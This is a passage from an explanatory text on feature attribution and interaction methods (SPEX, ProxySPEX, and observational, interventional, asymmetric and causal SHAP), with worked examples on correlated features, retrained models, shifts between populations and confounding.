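Kang and colleagues tested the resulting formulas by using them to predict the model's output for 10,000 new random masks of each text, and measured faithfulness with R². The table shows the results for film reviews, with 20 reviews in each group.

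| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

For the longest reviews, SPEX used an average of 82 terms. Its advantage was smaller on some other tasks, such as questions about paragraphs of 256 to 511 words, where it scored 0.48 and LIME scored 0.43. On short texts, regression can fit every pair or triple of words, and this sometimes did slightly better than SPEX.

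The negative scores for SHAP mean that adding up SHAP values predicted the outputs worse than a constant would. This is a reason not to use SHAP values as a formula for masked text, but the test is also harsh, because Kernel SHAP gives most weight to masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing, while a random mask hides about half the words. Real reviews aren't missing half their words, so even a high R² doesn't show that an explanation will hold for ordinary new texts.

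One small experiment tested a small Llama model on a puzzle in which a trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull a lever. The puzzle's final sentence adds that pulling the lever might cause a strain. The model answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, although that sentence should make the right answer more obvious. Consistent with those scores, removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

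SPEX can fail if a model has many important interactions, so its usefulness depends on how often only a few matter, a property called sparsity. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions for sparsity, including that very large groups have no effect and that the average output doesn't fall too sharply as more words are masked. It checked for sparsity on 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced language models' outputs on all masked versions of an input with little error. But testing every mask is practical only for short inputs, and 5% of interactions grows from about 51 for 10 words to more than 52,000 for 20.

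Interactions can also be compared with human labels. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction found by SPEX was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human labels contain no information about how the sentences combine. A method that scored each sentence separately and ranked those three highest would match the labels equally well.

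### Faster estimates from decision trees

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs to about a tenth. It trains boosted decision trees to predict the language model's output from the masks, then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms are usually enough. The experiments used 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 words or sentences, and the resulting formulas were about 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive regression.

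The trees work well because large interactions in language models often come with smaller ones. In x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, for example, a tree can split on x1 first and then pick up the effect of x2 in each branch. In tests on film reviews and image captions, removing one feature from a strong interaction left a group that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time on average. In simulations of five-way interactions without any smaller ones, the trees did badly because, as with GADGET's splits, no single first split reveals a pure interaction.

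ProxySPEX also reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the language model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors and adding them to the result. On 54 datasets, it reports lower errors than ProxySPEX when few model runs were available and lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ when many were available.

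The correction can be very noisy. For interactions of up to k features out of n, the researchers recommend it mainly when n is below 30 or the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1). For groups of three words in a 1,000-word text, that means far more than a million runs, so analysts working with long texts may have to leave the trees' errors uncorrected.

### Tests on new inputs

An interaction between words 12 and 40 of one review doesn't correspond to an interaction between words 12 and 40 of the next, so combining these explanations over a dataset again produces columns without a shared meaning. In another experiment, Butler and colleagues avoided this problem by using attention heads as the features. Each head computes part of the model's attention, and the heads are the same for every prompt.

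The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers. The researchers chose three layers at a time, giving 96 heads, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with each of 5,000 random sets of these heads switched off. They fitted ProxySPEX and an additive regression to the results, and used each to choose which heads to keep. They then tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions in the dataset.

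ProxySPEX's choices of heads gave higher accuracy on the new questions than the additive regression's, in all three groups of layers and at every number of heads tested. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to masked versions of one text, because the explanation of a whole dataset predicted which heads the model would need for questions that weren't used to build it.

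The evidence is still narrow because all the questions came from one school subject. With 111 questions, an accuracy of 70% also has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Because accuracy is an average, a head that matters for only two of the 120 questions can change it by at most 1.7 points, so the method might remove that head even if the model needs it for other subjects.

A theoretical result shows how badly such predictions can fail. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) considers what recorded activity and outputs can reveal about an intervention, such as increasing the activity of one feature. Suppose two neurons always have equal activity, h1 = h2, and the output is always h1 + h2. The formula

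h1 + h2 + t·(h1 − h2)

fits these records perfectly for any t. But if we increase h1 alone by 1, the output changes by 1 + t, which could be any number. The paper proves that the same is true whenever an intervention moves the activity partly in a direction that the records don't cover.

This matters in practice because a layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096 independent directions, and records of 1,000 different states cover at most 999 of them. The proof applies only to inference from records, so a researcher who has the network can still carry out the intervention and measure the result. Pasting the tag onto the Ferrari was such a test for the horse classifier.

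## Correlated features, retrained models and causal claims

A summary of attributions can rank a feature highly even if the model never uses it. For example, suppose the model is f = x1 and the data also contain a second feature, x2. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, and both are standard normal, so the average prediction is 0.

Interventional SHAP gives x2 a value of zero because changing x2 never changes the output, but observational SHAP gives it credit because x2 carries information about x1. If we know only x2, the expected values of x1 and the output are both 0.9·x2.

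| Order | Credited to x1 | Credited to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | x1 | 0 |
| x2, then x1 | x1 − 0.9·x2 | 0.9·x2 |
| Average (observational SHAP) | x1 − 0.45·x2 | 0.45·x2 |

The attribution of x2 is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.45, so its mean absolute attribution is about 0.8 times that, or 0.36. The attribution of x1 has a variance of 1 + 0.45² − 2 × 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.39, which gives a mean absolute attribution of 0.50. Interventional SHAP gives mean absolute attributions of 0.80 for x1 and 0 for x2.

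In a dependence plot of the observational values, the dots for x2 lie exactly on a rising straight line, while those for x1 are scattered around one. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that x2 has the simpler and more reliable effect.

Adding more unused features makes this worse. If a dataset contains nine exact copies of x1, whichever of the ten features comes first in an order gets all the credit, so each gets a tenth on average. The mean absolute attribution of x1 falls from 0.80 to 0.08, although the model hasn't changed.

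### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this makes observational SHAP the wrong tool. They distinguish a person's real features from the model's inputs, which are the numbers entered into it. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relationships in the outside world. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set it to a value and leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, as interventional SHAP does.

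The Shapley conditions apply to the value function, not to the model, so they allow credit for features the model doesn't use. Learning x2 changes the expected output, so a fair division of that change gives x2 a share. Langbein and colleagues prove a similar result for survival models. In the log hazard, a feature without a direct effect has no main effect under interventional SHAP, but it can have one under observational SHAP if it depends on a feature whose effect changes over time.

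Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also objects that observational SHAP averages contradictory causal explanations. In the table above, the first row is the explanation if x1 caused x2, and the second is the explanation if x2 caused x1. Averaging them is a good reason not to read the values causally, but it is a weaker objection if the analyst only wants to know how much each feature reveals about the prediction.

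*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the purpose. Interventional SHAP is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know how a particular model works, such as a rejected loan applicant. Observational SHAP is "true to the data" and suits a scientist studying relationships in the data the model learned from.

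To test the first case, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each borrower's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their dataset averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model the interventional attribution is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its average, so no other ranking could do better.

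In the second, more informative test, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP. If the Lasso picks the wrong gene from a group, observational SHAP still gives some credit to the right one. It also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect, so the ranking is best used as a list of candidates for further experiments.

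A simpler solution worked about as well. The researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and explained it with interventional SHAP. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the estimates needed for the observational method took six hours.

Credit for unused features can occasionally be useful. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 Americans with a linear model that did not include body mass index. Observational SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with waist circumference and other features in the model. The researchers suggest that an auditor could use this to detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature such as race, though they acknowledge that the auditor could also look for such substitutes by calculating ordinary correlations.

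The main argument against interventional SHAP is that it relies on the model's outputs for impossible inputs. In Frye and colleagues' census data example, it can combine "never married" with "husband". According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland argue that this can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. For example, suppose the model is 10·x1 − 9·x2 and x1 and x2 are nearly equal. When both are 1, the prediction is only 1, but the attributions are 10 and −9.

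Those numbers do describe the model, since its output would jump from 1 to 10 if someone entered x2 as 0 by mistake. But they would mislead a reader who took them as the effects of two real quantities that hardly ever differ. Rozenfeld replies that extrapolation is not a flaw in the principle but a practical problem with the data or the model that can often be partly fixed. That doesn't much help an analyst whose model is already finished, and the ring example showed that outputs far from the data can hide a feature completely.

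### Similar predictions, different summaries

Being true to the model has a drawback when several models could have worked equally well. Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.99, and one model outputs x1 while another outputs (x1 + x2)/2. Their predictions typically differ by only 0.07, while the predictions themselves have a standard deviation of about 1. The table gives the mean absolute attributions.

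| Model | Interventional: x1 | Interventional: x2 | Observational: x1 | Observational: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Interventional SHAP correctly shows that the first model ignores x2 and the second uses it. Observational SHAP hardly distinguishes the two models, which makes it worse for understanding a model but better for learning about the data.

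Analysts often can't tell from accuracy which model is better. Suppose the true outcome is x1 plus random noise with a variance of 1. The mean squared error is 1 for the first model and 1.005 for the second. This difference would reach twice its standard error only with about 3,200 test samples. With fewer samples, chance could easily decide which model an analyst chooses, and therefore whether x2 ranks joint first or last. Because similarly accurate models can produce such different rankings, someone could also deliberately build one that looks harmless in these summaries.

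### Retraining the model

Many training methods use random numbers, so training twice on the same data can produce different models. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for personalized prognosis in pancreatic cancer*, Tsai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) predicted the survival of 8,864 patients in Taiwan. Whenever they retrained their best model, which used XGBoost, features of similar importance could swap places in the ranking, even with the same settings.

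They therefore trained the model repeatedly and kept a running average of its SHAP interaction values. After each round, they compared the new ranking with the previous one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. They stopped after 15 models, when training more models no longer made the rankings noticeably more stable.

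This is better than publishing the ranking from a single run, but it measures how stable the average is, not how closely the models agree. The fifteenth model contributes only a fifteenth of the average, so the last two averaged rankings will be similar even if the individual models differ a lot. Comparing the 15 separate rankings would show how much a single run can be trusted.

The average of the 15 models' SHAP values also explains a different model, one that averages their 15 outputs, because SHAP values add up when models are combined. If half the models used only x1 and the other half only x2, the averaged values would give each feature 0.40, although no individual model uses both. A hospital that deployed one of the models would then have a summary that didn't describe the model it was using.

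Tsai and colleagues also checked whether their treatment of missing data affected the results. They compared their main model, which handled missing values directly, with models trained on five versions of the dataset with the gaps filled in. Kendall's τ between the two approaches' rankings was 0.95 for features and 0.89 for interactions, so about 97.5% of pairs of features and 94.5% of pairs of interactions kept the same order. The lower figure for interactions suggests that their ranking should be read with more caution.

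The study's confidence intervals are much less convincing as a measure of stability. The attributions imply that patients who had surgery died at 0.468 times the rate of those who didn't, with an interval from 0.467 to 0.470. Even if all 8,864 patients had died and exactly half had undergone surgery, an ordinary estimate of this ratio would have a wider interval, from about 0.45 to 0.49. The published interval presumably comes from resampling existing attributions, without retraining the model on different patients.

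Retraining with fixed settings also explores only some of the models that fit the data well. *φ-Table* cites research on larger collections of such models, called Rashomon sets. This research shows that equally accurate models can support different explanations. In 2023, Gabriel Laberge and colleagues proposed ranking one feature above another only when all sufficiently accurate models agree on their order. This gives a partial ranking, in which some pairs of features have no order.

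A partial ranking can leave out a lot. Consider all the models of the form

w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 + 0.2·x3

where w is between 0 and 1, x3 is an independent standard normal feature, and x1 and x2 again have a correlation of 0.99. These models make nearly identical predictions. Their interventional summaries don't agree on the order of x1 and x2. They don't even agree that x1 is more important than x3, because x1 has no importance when w is 0, and the same is true of x2 when w is 1. No comparison between individual features survives.

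If we group x1 and x2 by adding their attributions for each sample before averaging the absolute values, the pair scores about 0.80 in every model, compared with 0.16 for x3. The pair matters most in every model, and only how the attribution is split between x1 and x2 varies. For strongly correlated features, a group score is therefore often more reliable than individual scores.

### Moving to another population

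A ranking can also change when the model stays the same. In *A Multicohort Machine Learning Framework to Predict Mortality in Elderly Patients*, Yang and Zhang (2026) trained an XGBoost model to predict deaths among older Europeans with heart disease. They then explained its predictions for other Europeans, for 4,835 Americans and for 2,130 people in China. The table shows some of the mean absolute attributions.

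| Feature | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.056 |
| Gender | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Self-rated health | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Word recall | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

Age ranked first everywhere, but the ranks of other features varied. Self-rated health was fourth in Europe, fifth in the United States and sixth in China. Moderate physical activity was third in Europe and second in China.

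Yang and Zhang suggest that these changes reflect differences in culture and healthcare that influence how each factor contributes to mortality, but the comparison can't show this because the same model made all the predictions. A given set of inputs produces the same output in every country, so the rankings can change only because the people or the background data differ. For example, the Chinese participants had a median age of 61, compared with 73 in the other two groups. If the model's risk curve is flatter at younger ages, age will matter less to its predictions for China even if ageing is equally dangerous there.

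Differences in how the data were coded may also explain some of the changes. The middle half of the values for moderate activity runs from 2 to 4 in Europe but from 0 to 7 in China, which suggests that the surveys recorded it on different scales. For one high-risk European patient, a high activity value raised the predicted risk. Yang and Zhang call this paradoxical and suggest that the patient was compensating for declining health, but a scale on which high values mean little activity would also explain it.

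The model also predicted fewer than half of the deaths that occurred in the American group, although it ranked those patients well by risk. Explanations of its predictions for that group therefore explain risk estimates that are much too low.

Training a separate model in each population is a better way to look for real differences. Yang and Zhang did something similar when selecting features, using random forests and a different importance score. Age again ranked first in all three groups, followed by moderate activity in Europe, grip strength in the United States and vigorous activity in China. These differences are still hard to interpret, because activity and grip strength probably both reflect general fitness, and a forest can use one in place of the other.

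### Why an attribution is not a causal effect

Neither kind of SHAP shows what would happen to the outcome if someone changed a feature in the real world. Suppose a treatment has no effect. Half of patients are frail, and 80% of frail patients die, compared with 40% of the rest. Doctors treat 25% of frail patients and 75% of the others. Nobody records frailty, so treatment is the model's only feature.

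Among treated patients, a quarter are frail, so the death rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. Among untreated patients, three quarters are frail, and the death rate is 70%. An accurate model will predict these figures. The average prediction is 60%, so being treated gets an attribution of −10 percentage points and being untreated gets +10. With only one feature, interventional and observational SHAP are identical, so under both methods a useless treatment appears to cut the risk of death by 20 points.

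Frailty is a confounder here because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose the hospital records it and the model learns to use frailty alone. Interventional SHAP then gives treatment a value of zero, which is correct. Observational SHAP still gives treatment −5 points for a treated patient who isn't frail, because learning that a patient was treated, before knowing their frailty, makes frailty less likely. Interventional SHAP is correct only because the model now includes the confounder, and an analyst can rarely be sure that a dataset includes every confounder.

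The attributions in the pancreatic cancer study imply that surgery and chemotherapy each roughly halve the death rate. Tsai and colleagues warn that these are associations, not causal effects, since doctors may avoid treating patients who are frail or whose disease is progressing quickly. Timing adds another bias, because a patient who dies a week after diagnosis, before a planned operation, counts as untreated. This makes surgery look more effective than it is.

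The same paper also suggests that doctors could use attributions to show patients how changes in smoking or body mass index might affect their prognosis. This would treat the attributions as causal, so the warning about treatments applies here too. For instance, advanced cancer can cause low body mass index, in which case gaining weight might not help.

Sometimes the outcome causes the features. If a model diagnoses an infection from a patient's temperature, a fever will receive a large attribution, but cooling the patient doesn't remove the infection.

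### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Two variants of SHAP use knowledge about causes. Frye and colleagues proposed one of them, asymmetric Shapley values, in 2019. These can average over only the orders of revealing features in which known causes come before their effects, instead of over every order. A cause then gets the credit for everything it reveals about its effects. This breaks symmetry, the rule that two features with identical roles in the value function get equal credit.

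One test of asymmetric SHAP values used a neural network that predicts income from census data with 12 features. It included only the feature orders that put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight, such as education and marital status, which is one order in 495. Averaged over the dataset, sex had a fairly small ordinary SHAP value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. The model depended on sex mostly through features such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

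The method needs only a partial order of causes, but it uses the observational value function and so treats every correlation between an earlier and a later feature as an effect of the earlier one. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead changed the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here "do" means that someone intervenes in the real world to set the features in S to their values, and the other features respond as they naturally would. Interventional SHAP, despite its name, changes only the model's inputs, so the other features don't respond.

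Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a linear model with an unused feature. The table shows the attribution of the unused x2 when their results are applied to the model f = x1, again with a correlation of 0.9.

| Relationship | Interventional | Observational | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | 0 | 0.45·x2 | 0.9·x2 | 0.45·x2 |
| x1 causes x2 | 0 | 0.45·x2 | 0 | 0 |
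| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | 0.45·x2 | 0.45·x2 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.45·x2 | 0.45·x2 | 0.45·x2 |

The causal version gives x2 credit only if changing x2 would change x1. That credit reflects an indirect effect, since x2 influences the prediction only through x1. Interventional SHAP gives x2 no credit because it measures only direct effects. All four relationships can produce the same data, so the analyst needs outside knowledge to tell which row applies.

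Heskes and colleagues applied the method to bicycle rentals, where season affects temperature. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Interventional SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, while asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season. Causal values attributed them to both season and temperature, which reflects that 13°C is warm for December and cool for October.

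To get these values, the researchers had to specify which groups of features come first, and whether correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from the features affecting each other. They also assumed that all the features together follow a normal distribution. This can't be exactly true, because two of the features are the sine and cosine of the date, which always lie on a circle.

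Asymmetric values are more sensitive to mistakes in the causal order than symmetric causal values. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent yes-or-no features differ and 0 if they are the same, with all combinations equally common. When the output is 1, each feature gets an ordinary attribution of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first feature causes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, even though the first has no effect on the second. The symmetric causal values stay at ¼. Heskes and colleagues still see a case for asymmetric values when events have a clear time order, because people often give most of the credit to the original cause.

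Even with a correct causal diagram, both variants explain the model's prediction, not the outcome. In the treatment example with frailty unrecorded, treatment is the only feature, so its causal Shapley value is still −10 points for a treated patient. The mistake is in what the model learned, and no rule for dividing up the prediction can correct it. If treatment were assigned randomly, both groups would contain equal shares of frail patients, the model would predict a 60% risk for everyone, and the attribution of treatment would be zero.
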